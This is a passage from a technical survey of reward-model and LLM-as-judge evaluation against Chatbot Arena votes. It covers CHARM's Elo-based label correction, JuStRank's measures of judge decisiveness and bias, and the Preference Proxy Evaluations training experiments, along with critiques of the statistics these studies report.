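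Normally, the answer with the higher score would become the preferred one in each pair, so the labels would inherit the reward model's bias. CHARM first adds a fixed offset, Δ, to all of the overrated chatbot's scores. If s_i^O and s_i^R are the scores of the overrated and reference chatbots on prompt i, Δ is chosen to make

(1/N) · Σ σ(s_i^O + Δ − s_i^R) = P_Elo

as nearly true as possible. The left side is the RM-derived win rate after the correction. It rises steadily with Δ, so exactly one value matches the Elo-derived win rate. For an overrated chatbot, Δ is negative.

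An invented example with five prompts shows what happens to the labels. Before the correction, the margins in favor of Gemma-SimPO give it an average win probability of 79%. An offset of −2.2 brings this down to 42%:

| Prompt | Margin before | Margin after | Preferred answer before | Preferred answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.6 | +1.4 | Gemma-SimPO | Gemma-SimPO |
| 2 | +2.6 | +0.4 | Gemma-SimPO | Gemma-SimPO |
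| 3 | +1.6 | −0.6 | Gemma-SimPO | GPT-4o-mini |
| 4 | +1.2 | −1.0 | Gemma-SimPO | GPT-4o-mini |
| 5 | −0.2 | −2.4 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini |

The labels flip only on pairs that Gemma-SimPO won by a margin between 0 and 2.2. The reward model then trains for one pass through the relabeled pairs with the usual Bradley-Terry loss. Its input doesn't include Δ or the chatbots' names, so it can only learn the new labels from features of the answers.

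The method needs only two arena ratings and no new human labels, but a single offset cannot identify which answers the reward model scored wrongly. For example, the reward model may have been most wrong about prompt 1, where Gemma-SimPO perhaps wrote a flashy but false answer, and right about prompts 3 and 4. CHARM would then keep the bad label and reverse two good ones. The share of wins would match the arena, but the wins would be assigned to the wrong prompts.

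Zhu and colleagues respond with category-wise offsets, which use a separate Δ for each kind of prompt. This would help if a reward model overrated Gemma-SimPO's poetry but judged its code correctly. Within each category, however, the offset would still reverse the narrowest wins first, whether or not those wins were mistaken.

### Results on reward model benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues used RM-Bench to test whether the relabeled pairs made reward models more accurate. RM-Bench consists of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. The answers in a pair often differ only subtly in content, and the benchmark varies their style separately. The researchers compared three versions of each reward model: the original, one trained further on its own uncorrected labels, and one trained on the corrected labels. The second version is a control for the effect of extra training.

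| Reward model | Chat, original | Chat, corrected labels | Average, original | Average, own labels | Average, corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-RM | 68.7 | 73.9 | 69.9 | 70.0 | 71.5 |
| FsfairX-RM | 62.5 | 64.5 | 67.7 | 67.6 | 68.5 |
| Mistral-RM | 60.8 | 63.2 | 64.7 | 65.2 | 65.2 |
| GRM-RM | 63.6 | 66.2 | 67.9 | 68.4 | 69.0 |
| BTRM-RM | 60.0 | 60.2 | 66.3 | 65.8 | 66.0 |

The scores are percentages of pairs that the reward model ordered correctly, and the averages cover chat, math, code and safety. Across the five reward models, the overall average rose by 0.74 points. Chat improved most, which makes sense if the bias lies in how answers to everyday requests are written. Mistral-RM's average rose as much with its own labels as with the corrected ones. BTRM-RM, which had the lowest mismatch degree, ended slightly below its original average.

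RM-Bench also sorts its pairs by difficulty. In the easy pairs, the better answer has more detail and formatting. In the hard pairs, the worse answer does, so a reward model that favors this style will get them wrong. After CHARM's correction, all five reward models improved on the easy pairs, by 1.0 to 2.7 points, but only Skywork-RM and FsfairX-RM improved on the hard ones. The other three lost 1.2 to 2.3 points there. If CHARM worked by reducing a preference for elaborate answers, the hard pairs should have improved most. For these three models, the correction may even have increased their reliance on style.

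Skywork-RM's response to emoji did change, with its preference ratio falling from 2.38 to 0.61, where 1 is neutral. Neutrality may not be the right target, since voters could have their own view of emoji, but a swing from a strong preference to a clear aversion looks like an overcorrection. The reward model may have learned to associate emoji with Gemma-SimPO's answers and to penalize emoji even in good answers from other chatbots.

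Zhu and colleagues argue that the mismatch degree predicts where the correction will help. Over eleven pairs of chatbots, it had a correlation of 0.747 with the improvement after correction. With so few pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation would run from about 0.27 to 0.93 even if the pairs were independent. They are not, because every pair with a high mismatch degree includes Gemma-SimPO, so the correlation could largely reflect something peculiar to that chatbot.

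The researchers also repeated the correction of Skywork-RM with other chatbots in place of Gemma-SimPO, keeping GPT-4o-mini as the reference:

| Chatbot treated as overrated | Mismatch degree | Change in chat | Change in average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-SimPO | 0.639 | +5.2 | +1.6 |
| Gemma-2-27b-it | 0.225 | +2.0 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-2-9b-it | 0.155 | +2.2 | +0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 0.088 | +1.8 | +0.5 |
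| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 0.048 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.032 | +0.1 | −0.1 |

The pattern holds without Gemma-SimPO, although five chatbots are too few to be sure of it. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct doesn't quite fit the theory, because it had almost no mismatch to correct but still produced about a third as much improvement as Gemma-SimPO.

A reward model's better benchmark scores matter mainly if they lead to better chatbots. In a first test of this, Zhu and colleagues used the corrected reward model to help train chatbots with DPO, and the chatbots improved on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. The result is encouraging because it goes beyond scoring existing answers. But following checkable instructions is a small part of what people want from a chatbot, and no one voted on the trained chatbots' answers.

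### Chatbots outside the correction

After the correction, Skywork-RM's mismatch degree for Gemma-SimPO and GPT-4o-mini fell from 0.639 to 0.03. This shows only that the training worked as intended, because the researchers chose the labels to match that pair's Elo-derived win rate. A better test is whether the reward model also gives more accurate win rates for chatbots not used in the correction.

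Zhu and colleagues rescored the 24 chatbots' AlpacaEval answers and computed their win rates against two such opponents, Qwen2-72B-Instruct and Mistral-large-2402. The RM-derived win rates moved closer to the Elo-derived ones, so the correction did more than lower the reward model's scores for Gemma-SimPO.

The improvement could come from fairer judgment of the different chatbots or from a change of scale. If the original margins were too large and the extra training shrank them, all the win rates would move towards 50%, and many would be closer to the arena's even if the order of the chatbots stayed the same. Checking whether that order also moved closer to the arena's would help distinguish the two explanations.

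The arena's ratings change over time, which might force developers to repeat the correction. Between two versions of the leaderboard, GPT-4o-mini gained 43 points and Gemma-SimPO gained 62, which narrowed the gap between them from 57 points to 38. Using the new ratings raised Gemma-SimPO's target win rate from 42% to 45%. With that target, Skywork-RM's average on RM-Bench was 71.4 instead of 71.5, and its chat score was 72.5 instead of 73.9. Zhu and colleagues call the difference negligible, which is fair for the average, but the chat score's gain from the correction shrank by about a quarter.

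The CHARM paper also extends the method to four chatbots at once, each with its own offset. Only the differences between offsets matter, so the method has three numbers to adjust and six pairwise win rates to match, and it generally cannot match them all. The RM-Bench average was 71.6, practically the same as with one overrated chatbot.

### Why not train on the votes themselves?

Arena ratings can improve a reward model, but training on the votes behind them did not work better. When Zhu and colleagues trained Skywork-RM on a public set of 55,000 real arena battles, its RM-Bench average fell from 69.9 to 60.4. The mismatch degree for Gemma-SimPO and GPT-4o-mini fell only to 0.459, which corresponds to a win rate of about 69% for Gemma-SimPO, still far above the arena's 42%.

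They attribute this to the battles containing too few examples of the chatbots that need correcting, especially small research chatbots like Gemma-SimPO. A rating can still be reliable when direct comparisons are scarce, because chatbots share opponents. CHARM then uses that one rating to label thousands of new answers.

This probably explains why the bias persisted, but not why accuracy fell so much. Nearly two thirds of the fall came from the safety category, which dropped from 95.9 to 71.7, while math and code barely changed. RM-Bench has its own answer key, and a reward model that learned to follow arena voters could lose points wherever the voters disagree with the key, as they likely do on refusals of harmful requests. The low score is a good reason not to use this reward model for safety training, but it doesn't show that training on votes made it worse at predicting votes.

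### Judges that explain their verdicts

All five reward models in the main test return a single number. Zhu and colleagues also tested *generative* reward models, which write a verdict in words, often after some reasoning. Six of these judged DeepSeek-V3's answers to 1,000 prompts against Gemma-SimPO's, with the order of the answers shuffled. The reported mismatch degrees imply that DeepSeek-V3 should win about 71% of the time according to the arena ratings.

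Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B was the most biased, choosing DeepSeek-V3 in only 34% of cases. Llama-3.1-8B, which had no special training as a judge, split its verdicts 500 to 499. The two reasoning models came closest to the voters. When they named a winner, Qwen3-8B chose DeepSeek-V3 77% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 chose it 79% of the time.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, which teaches these models to reason before they answer, may reduce model preference bias. DeepSeek-R1 is weak evidence for this because it might favor DeepSeek-V3, which comes from the same company. Qwen3-8B does not have this problem. Both models judged Gemma-SimPO slightly more harshly than the voters did, perhaps because a verdict counts as a whole win even where people would be divided.

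### The search for what reward models overrate

CHARM identifies which chatbots a reward model overrates, but it doesn't explain what in their answers inflates their scores. Other researchers have looked for the cause in the reward model's origins, its training data and particular features of the answers.

*RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark study, found that reward models slightly favor answers from the language model they were built on. A reward model built on Llama ranked Llama's answers higher than reward models built on other models did. Training data mattered too, since reward models trained on preference data from the Tulu project favored Tulu's answers more than reward models trained on Skywork's data did. But a shared base model can't explain Gemma-SimPO's high scores, because Skywork-RM, which overrated it most, is built on Llama, not Gemma.

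*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared reward models' choices with people's on pairs of answers that differed in a single feature. The models preferred the more structured answer in 89.5% of pairs and the more verbose one in 60.1%. On vague answers and answers full of jargon, they disagreed with people more than half the time. The paper proposes adding training pairs in which the answer with the unwanted feature is labeled as rejected. Like CHARM, this changes the labels the reward model learns from, but it chooses them by feature rather than by chatbot.

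*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) is the closest later study of model preference bias. It measured how typical an answer was of a particular language model by comparing the probability that model assigned to the text with the median for nine other models. It then correlated this measure with the scores of five reward models on 4,800 answers to prompts from real users. The absolute correlation averaged only about 0.1, but was between 0.2 and 0.4 for some combinations of reward model and language model. Some styles raised the score and others lowered it, and the newest reward models were affected about as much as an old one.

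An answer in the style of a good model may deserve a higher score, so these correlations alone don't prove unfairness. CHARM has the advantage here because arena ratings independently measure how much people like each chatbot. However, Fein and colleagues argue that the sensitivity to style is hard to separate from content and varies from prompt to prompt, so a simple global correction "cannot work". This is a serious objection to CHARM's single offset but not a decisive one, because CHARM uses the offset only to choose labels, and the reward model that trains on them can learn a more complicated correction.

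Fein and colleagues also found evidence that corrections can overshoot, as CHARM's may have done with emoji. They had reward models compare wrong answers to math problems with short and long correct ones. An older reward model was more likely to choose the correct answer when it was long. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

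*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) cites CHARM but describes a method that doesn't require anyone to identify misleading features or overrated chatbots. A language model lists the qualities that make an answer good, such as factual accuracy or relevance, and rewrites answers to be better or worse in one of them. The method also attaches pairs of answers to an unrelated question and labels each pair a tie, which trains the reward model not to reward style when neither answer is relevant. The method raised accuracy by up to 5.4% on RewardBench, the predecessor of *RewardBench 2*. Unlike CHARM's labels, each label has a specific reason, but that reason comes from a language model's criteria rather than from voters.

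*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), a newer method, changes only the reward model's final step, which multiplies the model's internal representation of an answer by a list of weights to get the score. It finds the directions in that representation that are associated with features such as length and confidence, then reduces the weights along them. For each new data set, it identifies the features that most influence the scores and corrects for those, without using data on which answers people preferred.

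The researchers tested the edit on real arena votes in which people had preferred the less polished answer. Mistral-RM, one of the five reward models in *CHARM*, agreed with the voters on 20% of these pairs before the edit and 56% after it. The first figure is low partly because the pairs were chosen to be difficult, and 56% is only a little better than guessing. A correction could also do well on these pairs by penalizing style too much, which would make it less accurate on pairs where voters did prefer the more polished answer. To limit this, the researchers allowed only edits that kept the loss of accuracy on ordinary preference data within a fixed limit.

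Mistral-RM's accuracy on the hard pairs of RM-Bench fell from 37.5% to 36.3% with CHARM and, in a separate study by Liu, Miao and colleagues, rose from 44.6% to 55.4% with BiasReducer. That study did not compare the two methods, and the different starting figures suggest that the tests differed in some detail, so the sizes of the changes aren't directly comparable. Still, the opposite directions support the suspicion that CHARM's corrected labels did little to reduce this reward model's reliance on style.

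## JuStRank: reward models as judges that rank whole systems

CHARM tested five reward models and concentrated on a few chatbots that those models overrated. *JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) made a broader comparison, using 48 judges, eight of them reward models, to rank 63 chatbots and checking each ranking against the arena's. The best reward model did about as well as the best general-purpose language models, but nearly all the judges misjudged some chatbots in ways that more data would not fix.

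### How the judges ranked 63 chatbots

The 40 judges that were not reward models came from ten language models, each prompted in four ways:

- rate an answer from 0 to 100;
- give it one of five labels, from "Very Bad" to "Very Good";
- say yes or no to whether it is good, with the probability of "yes" as the score;
- compare it with the answer of a fixed opponent, the March 2023 version of GPT-4.

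All 48 judges scored the chatbots' answers to the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests from arena visitors, producing about 1.5 million scores. Gera and colleagues used each judge's scores to rank the systems in four ways: by average score, median score, share of wins over the other chatbots, and a Bradley-Terry fit in which the answer with the higher score wins each battle.

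The reference ranking came from data published in August 2024, covering about 300,000 English battles in the arena's "Hard Prompts" category. It included 59 of the 63 chatbots. The published data left out the prompts and answers, so the judges did not see the same texts as the voters. Arena-Hard's designers chose its prompts to resemble this category, and Gera and colleagues assume the resemblance is close enough.

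They compared rankings with Kendall's τ (tau), which looks at every pair of chatbots:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

τ is 1 for identical rankings and near 0 for unrelated ones. The 59 chatbots form 1,711 pairs, so a τ of 0.82 means that the judge reversed about 150 of them (about 9%). The votes leave the order of closely rated chatbots uncertain, so some of those reversals aren't errors by the judge.

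### Small reward models kept up with large language models

In the Bradley-Terry rankings, the reward models had τ values from 0.63 to 0.82, with a median of 0.74. The prompted judges' values ranged from 0.37 to 0.82, with a median of 0.73. The best reward model, URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, matched the best prompted judge, Qwen2.5-72B, which has nine times as many parameters.

Users of a reward model also don't have to choose a judging prompt. When language models acted as judges, the choice of prompt mattered nearly as much as the choice of model. Mistral-Large had a τ of 0.81 when it gave labels and 0.37 when it answered yes or no. Asking judges for numbers or labels worked best on average. Asking them to compare responses with those of a fixed opponent worked less well, although many researchers recommend comparisons over grades.

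Gera and colleagues found no significant difference between their methods of combining the scores. URM's four rankings all had a τ between 0.81 and 0.82. Averaging scores and counting wins can give very different win rates, but here they ordered the chatbots about equally well.

### Decisiveness: the right winner by too much

Many judges agreed with voters about which chatbot was better but exaggerated the gap. Where voters preferred the stronger chatbot about 80% of the time, Llama-3.1-405B tended to prefer it more than 90% of the time. Gera and colleagues call this tendency *decisiveness*.

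JuStRank measures how much a judge exaggerates or understates the voters' win rates. It takes 968 pairs of chatbots that had met in the arena, counts each judge's wins without ties, and fits a curve that predicts the judge's win rate from the voters'. The curve is the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution whose two parameters both equal α. When α is 1, the curve is a straight line and the judge neither exaggerates nor understates. A larger α bends the line into an S, which pushes the judge's win rates towards 0% and 100%. When α is 2, the curve is 3w² − 2w³, where w is the voters' win rate.

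| Voters' win rate | Judge's win rate, α = 2 | Judge's win rate, α = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 64% | 70% | 81% |
| 80% | 90% | 98% |

A judge with an α of 5 turns a 100-point rating lead into one of about 250 points. The reward models were moderately decisive, with α between 1.4 and 2.5, while some judges that gave labels had an α above 5.

Part of this exaggeration comes from counting wins, which ignores how divided people are on each prompt. Gera and colleagues also suspect that some judges give higher scores to responses written in the style of strong chatbots. The large differences between judges support this suspicion but don't prove it.

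Decisiveness is useful if the only goal is to learn which chatbot is better. Telling a 64% win rate from an even match at the usual 95% confidence level takes about 45 votes, but only about 20 prompts if the judge raises the rate to 70%. Decisiveness is misleading when someone reads the judge's win rate as the share of people who prefer a chatbot. CHARM's mismatch degree, for example, would count the exaggeration as an error.

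### Bias toward particular chatbots

Decisive judges automatically overrate strong chatbots and underrate weak ones. To find favoritism beyond that, Gera and colleagues compared a judge's win rates with those its own curve predicts, then averaged the difference over all of a chatbot's opponents. Suppose a judge with an α of 2 scores chatbot A against three others:

| Opponent | Voters' win rate for A | Predicted by the curve | Judge's win rate for A | Difference |
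|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 80% | 90% | 95% | +5 |
| C | 64% | 70% | 82% | +12 |
| D | 50% | 50% | 63% | +13 |

The judge's bias toward A is +10 percentage points. Without the correction for decisiveness, it would look like +15.

Most judges had a strong bias toward Athene-70B, and many ranked it first. Its developer made it by training a version of Llama 3 further with RLHF, so like Gemma-SimPO, it is an existing chatbot with extra preference training. Many judges were biased against GPT-4-0613, which ranked 27th in the arena but had a median rank of 38th among the judges. Combining judges' verdicts won't remove a bias that many of them share.

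A judge's overall tendency to bias is the standard deviation of its biases over all chatbots. For the reward models, the three measures were:

| Reward model | Kendall's τ | Decisiveness (α) | Spread of bias (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 0.819 | 1.84 | 8.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.778 | 2.46 | 10.0 |
| OffsetBias-RM-8B | 0.765 | 1.39 | 7.6 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 0.763 | 1.84 | 9.2 |
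| InternLM2-20B-reward | 0.717 | 1.90 | 9.8 |
| InternLM2-7B-reward | 0.712 | 2.35 | 11.3 |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 0.711 | 2.30 | 11.4 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 0.628 | 2.49 | 13.8 |

Even URM's error of 8.5 points is large. Between two otherwise evenly matched systems, it corresponds to about 60 rating points, more than twice the gap between first and tenth place in the arena in November 2026. Some of the error may come from differences between the arena's prompts and Arena-Hard's rather than from a fault in the reward model.

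Across all 48 judges, the less biased ones ranked chatbots better, as did the more decisive ones (ranking quality had a correlation of −0.56 with bias and 0.55 with decisiveness). The link with decisiveness may be indirect, because random mistakes both worsen a judge's ranking and pull its win rates towards 50%, which makes it look indecisive. Among the reward models, Eurus was the most decisive but produced the worst ranking.

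Language models can also favor their own answers when they act as judges. In *JuStRank*, Llama-3-70B overrated itself by about 15 points when it gave numbers or labels, but not when it answered yes or no. When *Decentralized Arena* (2025) used the same model as its only judge, that model ranked first and a fine-tuned version of it ranked second. Arena (2026) reports that AI judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do.

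### Accuracy on single answers was a poor guide

Gera and colleagues compared their results with accuracy on RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two answers. The most accurate judges did not always rank chatbots best. This fits the point that a judge's mistakes matter more to a ranking when they all favor the same chatbot. In *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, Gao, Liu and colleagues also found that a judge's accuracy on single outputs does not always match its usefulness for ranking.

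The comparison has some weaknesses. The prompts for language models differed slightly from RewardBench's, and developers may have tuned newer reward models to do well on that benchmark. Like RM-Bench, RewardBench has its own answer key, which arena voters may disagree with.

### How little a high rank correlation can mean

A high rank correlation is easy to get when chatbots differ widely in quality. For example, nine chatbots might fall into three tiers of three, with large gaps between the tiers. A judge that ranks the tiers correctly but orders the chatbots within each tier at random will get all 27 pairs from different tiers right, along with about half of the other nine. Its τ will average 0.75 and its Spearman's ρ (rho), another common measure, will average 0.90, even though it does no better than chance at ranking similar chatbots.

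Spearman's ρ depends on how far each chatbot moves between the two rankings. If d is the number of places a chatbot moves and n is the number of chatbots, then without ties

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

For nine chatbots this becomes 1 − Σd²/120. Swapping two neighbors adds 2 to the sum and lowers ρ by 1.67 percentage points.

*Auto-Arena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, May 2024) shows how much importance researchers have given such differences. The researchers replaced the arena's users with language models. One model wrote the questions, pairs of chatbots debated them, and a committee of five models picked the winners. The researchers treated arena scores as "a trustworthy indicator of human preferences" and reported a Spearman correlation of 91.67% with them on nine chatbots, compared with 85.71% for Arena-Hard, the best of the existing benchmarks they tested.

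A ρ of 91.67% means that Σd² is 10. This happens, for example, when one chatbot drops two places, the two it passes each move up one, and two pairs of neighbors swap elsewhere. With nine chatbots, the possible ρ nearest to Arena-Hard's score is 85.00%, which corresponds to a Σd² of 18. Exchanging two chatbots that stand two places apart adds 8 to the sum, so one such exchange could account for the whole difference.

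A correlation of 85.71% is impossible for nine chatbots without ties. It fits seven chatbots with a Σd² of 8, or eight with a Σd² of 12, so Arena-Hard probably had no results for one or two of the nine. If it ranked seven, its Σd² would be smaller than Auto-Arena's, despite its lower correlation.

When Zhao and colleagues also removed the debates, the correlation fell from 91.67% to 86.67%. They take this as proof that debates help, but one more chatbot moving two places could cause the same drop. If the nine chatbots were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the 91.67% correlation would run from roughly 60% to 98%.

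The choice of chatbots can affect the results more than the choice of method. When Zhao and colleagues added six chatbots, Auto-Arena stayed at 92.14% but Arena-Hard fell to 45.36%. An older benchmark, MT-Bench, rose from 82.86% to 88.73%.

### Newer judges and newer chatbots

Later studies found weaker agreement with the arena than *JuStRank* did, although they tested prompted language models rather than reward models. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) ranked 22 chatbots on the 750 prompts of a newer version of Arena-Hard. The judge, DeepSeek-V3, compared each chatbot with one fixed opponent, and each of the 22 took a turn as that opponent. The average τ with the arena ranking was 0.48, so on average the judge ordered about 60 of the 231 pairs of chatbots differently from the arena.

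The τ depended on the opponent and was lowest, at 0.32, with o3, the strongest chatbot. o3 beat every other chatbot on about 500 of the prompts, and those prompts don't help rank the others. But the rankings had an average τ of 0.90 with the one DeepSeek-V3 gave when it compared every pair directly, so using a fixed opponent explains little of the disagreement with voters. Either the judge had different preferences from the voters, or the benchmark's prompts differed too much from the voters' prompts.

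Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, avoided the second problem by having judges read the same answers that people had voted on. They took 4,000 arena battles between nine chatbots, all with a human vote for one side, and gave them to five recent language models. Before collecting the verdicts, they registered the prediction that the median τ would exceed 0.8. It was 0.67:

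| Judge | Agreement on single battles (κ) | Kendall's τ | Pairs reversed, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 |

Cohen's κ (kappa) is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Here, unlike in *JuStRank*, the judges that agreed with people more often on single battles also ranked the chatbots better. Five judges is a small sample, but κ may have predicted ranking quality better than RewardBench accuracy did because κ measures agreement with the same voters who produced the ranking.

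The two larger Claude models agreed with voters less than the cheaper Haiku did. Their judgments may depend more on correctness and less on presentation than voters' judgments do, but Han and Kim did not test this. GPT-6 Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, which may explain its poor result.

With only nine chatbots, τ could not show whether the judges' errors were random or biased. All five values were within the range that random errors would produce. The win rates were more informative, with Luna favoring Anthropic's chatbots by about 25 percentage points more than voters did. Opus and Sonnet placed Claude Opus 4 fourth, while voters placed it seventh.

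Collecting more verdicts from a biased judge did not help. On 23 pairs of chatbots with a clear human preference, Haiku and Flash-Lite reliably found the voters' favorite with 25 verdicts in all but one case, while Luna failed on 16 pairs even with the largest samples tested, up to 100 verdicts. Han and Kim recommend first collecting a small set of human votes to find out which judge suits the task. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses such votes to correct for the judge's bias. In its tests on arena data, raw verdicts from three language models gave biased win rates and could change the order of six chatbots. Calibrating with human labels on a tenth of the data brought the bias in the win rates close to zero.

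## Preference Proxy Evaluations: nine reward models used in training, then voted on in the arena

*JuStRank* compared reward models by how well they rank finished chatbots, but developers mostly use reward models to train new ones. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested that use directly in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* by training nine copies of one chatbot, each with a different reward model, and putting the results on Chatbot Arena. They then checked which measurements taken before training would have predicted the votes. Pair accuracy on arena battles predicted the votes best, while agreement with the arena's system ranking barely predicted them.

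### Cheap tests in place of training runs

Training runs and votes are expensive, so Frick and colleagues wanted cheaper tests that would lead to the same choice of reward model. They called their collection of tests Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE).

Half of PPE comes from the arena. The researchers drew 50,000 battles between 20 leading chatbots, with each chatbot appearing about equally often, and removed duplicates, personal information and harmful conversations. They then sampled 16,038 of the remaining battles, 55% of them in English. Each reward model scores both answers in every battle. PPE uses these scores to calculate the model's pair accuracy, excluding ties, and to rank the 20 chatbots. It then compares that ranking with the voters' ranking, using Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ.

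The nine reward models that Frick and colleagues used for training matched the voter's choice in 57% to 67% of these battles. No model could reach 100% because voters disagree with each other, but a crude formula that favors the longer answer matched the voter's choice in 59.8% of battles, more often than three of the nine models. When the shorter answer had won, the formula was right only 6% of the time.

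The other half of PPE uses automatic checks of correctness instead of votes. Its 2,555 prompts come from five standard benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, math, science, code and following instructions. Each prompt comes with 32 answers from a single chatbot. The researchers dropped prompts that the chatbot nearly always or nearly never got right, since these are of little use for testing a reward model.

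One test is to draw K of these answers at random, pick the one with the highest score and record how often it is correct. The share of correct picks rises with K if the reward model is good, but over-optimizing a flawed one can make the share rise and then fall. On answers by Llama-3-8B, the formula that favors length peaked at 45% correct, averaged over the five benchmarks, and fell to 32% by K = 32. Athene-RM-70B, the most accurate of the nine reward models, fell only from 67% to 65%.

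### Nine training runs and 12,190 votes

Frick and colleagues started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot from Meta. They took 7,000 prompts from the arena and 1,000 from a knowledge benchmark and a math benchmark, and had the chatbot write 16 answers to each. Each of the nine reward models scored all 128,000 answers. For every prompt, a reward model's top-scoring answer became the "chosen" one, and an answer from a randomly drawn position in its ranking became the "rejected" one. The researchers used the same position for all nine reward models on a given prompt, so that none got easier pairs than the others.

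They then trained a copy of the chatbot on each set of pairs with DPO, which minimizes

loss = −log σ( β · log[π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β · log[π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] )

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the chatbot in training gives answer y to prompt x, π₀(y|x) is that probability before training, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the chosen answer y⁺ becomes more likely, and the rejected answer y⁻ less likely, than before training. The reward model's scores only determine which answer is y⁺ and which is y⁻, and do not appear in the formula.

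For six days in September 2024, arena visitors compared the nine chatbots with each other, with the original model they were trained from, and with two other Llama models. Visitors cast 12,190 votes, and each chatbot took part in about 2,000 battles. Each chatbot had a neutral label, which the site showed only after the vote.

| Reward model used in training | Pair accuracy | Spearman's ρ with arena ranking | Arena rating of the trained chatbot |
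|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 1189 |
| *None (untrained original)* | – | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 0.76 | 1173 |
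| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 0.86 | 1172 |

The best chatbot gained 38 points, which means it should win 55% of its battles against the original. That gain closes about three quarters of the gap to Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which has nearly nine times as many parameters and was rated 1228 in the same test.

Four of the nine chatbots were rated slightly below the original, but within its 95% interval of 1168 to 1187, so training probably made little difference to how voters rated them. Larger reward models did not always produce better chatbots. The chatbot trained with Nemotron, which has 340 billion parameters, came last, and the one trained with InternLM2's 7-billion-parameter reward model scored 31 points higher than the one trained with the 20-billion-parameter version.

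### Which measurements predicted the votes

Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between their benchmark and the ratings after training, and they found that pair accuracy on the arena battles was the best single measure. Calculated from the table above, the correlation with the final ratings is 0.71 for pair accuracy over all battles and −0.05 for Spearman's ρ.

Of the nine reward models, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B came closest to the voters' ranking of the 20 chatbots, but it had the lowest pair accuracy and produced a chatbot rated slightly below the original. OffsetBias's ranking was the furthest from the voters', yet it produced the fourth-best chatbot. It also doesn't fit the rule about pair accuracy, since it agreed with voters less often than the formula that favors length.

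A reward model's results in its weakest categories were slightly more informative than its average. Frick and colleagues split the battles into six overlapping categories, such as math, coding and hard prompts, and put each category's accuracies on a common scale. When they scored each reward model by its results near the bottom of its range, the correlation rose to as much as 0.80. They suggest that a chatbot in training can exploit a weakness in any one area, even if the reward model is strong elsewhere. Their explanation is plausible, but a rise of a few hundredths across nine reward models is too small to support it.

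*RewardBench* (2024), then the standard test, did worse. It covers chat, reasoning and safety, and Frick and colleagues found a negative correlation between its scores and their arena ratings. This may be partly because they picked nine popular reward models that scored high on RewardBench. Differences among top scorers may come from tuning to the benchmark or from mistakes in its answer key. *Reward Model Evaluation in June 2025* (2025), a researcher's blog post, estimates that the accuracy of RewardBench's labels limits meaningful scores to about 95%, and that optimizing beyond that is probably counterproductive.

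The voters might also have rewarded length and formatting more than content. To check this, Frick and colleagues applied style control, which refits the ratings to separate out the effects of length and formatting. The best chatbot's lead over the original shrank from 38 points to 32, and the order of the chatbots hardly changed. Correlations with the human-vote measurements fell slightly, and those with the correctness measurements stayed the same. Longer answers and more bullet points therefore don't explain most of the improvement, though the adjustment covers only length and markdown formatting.

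### Choosing between answers from one chatbot

Frick and colleagues suggest that pair accuracy works better because it checks the reward model's judgment answer by answer, while a system ranking combines thousands of judgments. Another reason is that the reward model compares different chatbots in a system ranking, but compares several answers from the same chatbot in training.

Suppose chatbots A, B and C have arena ratings of 1300, 1200 and 1100, and a reward model gives every answer by A a score of 3, every answer by B a 2 and every answer by C a 1, regardless of quality. Its scores rank the three chatbots in the same order as the arena. But if a developer uses it to train B, all 16 of B's answers to a prompt get a score of 2, so the scores can't identify the best answer or give training anything to learn from.

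In general, one can write the score of an answer as a sum:

r(x, y) = a(author) + b(x, y)

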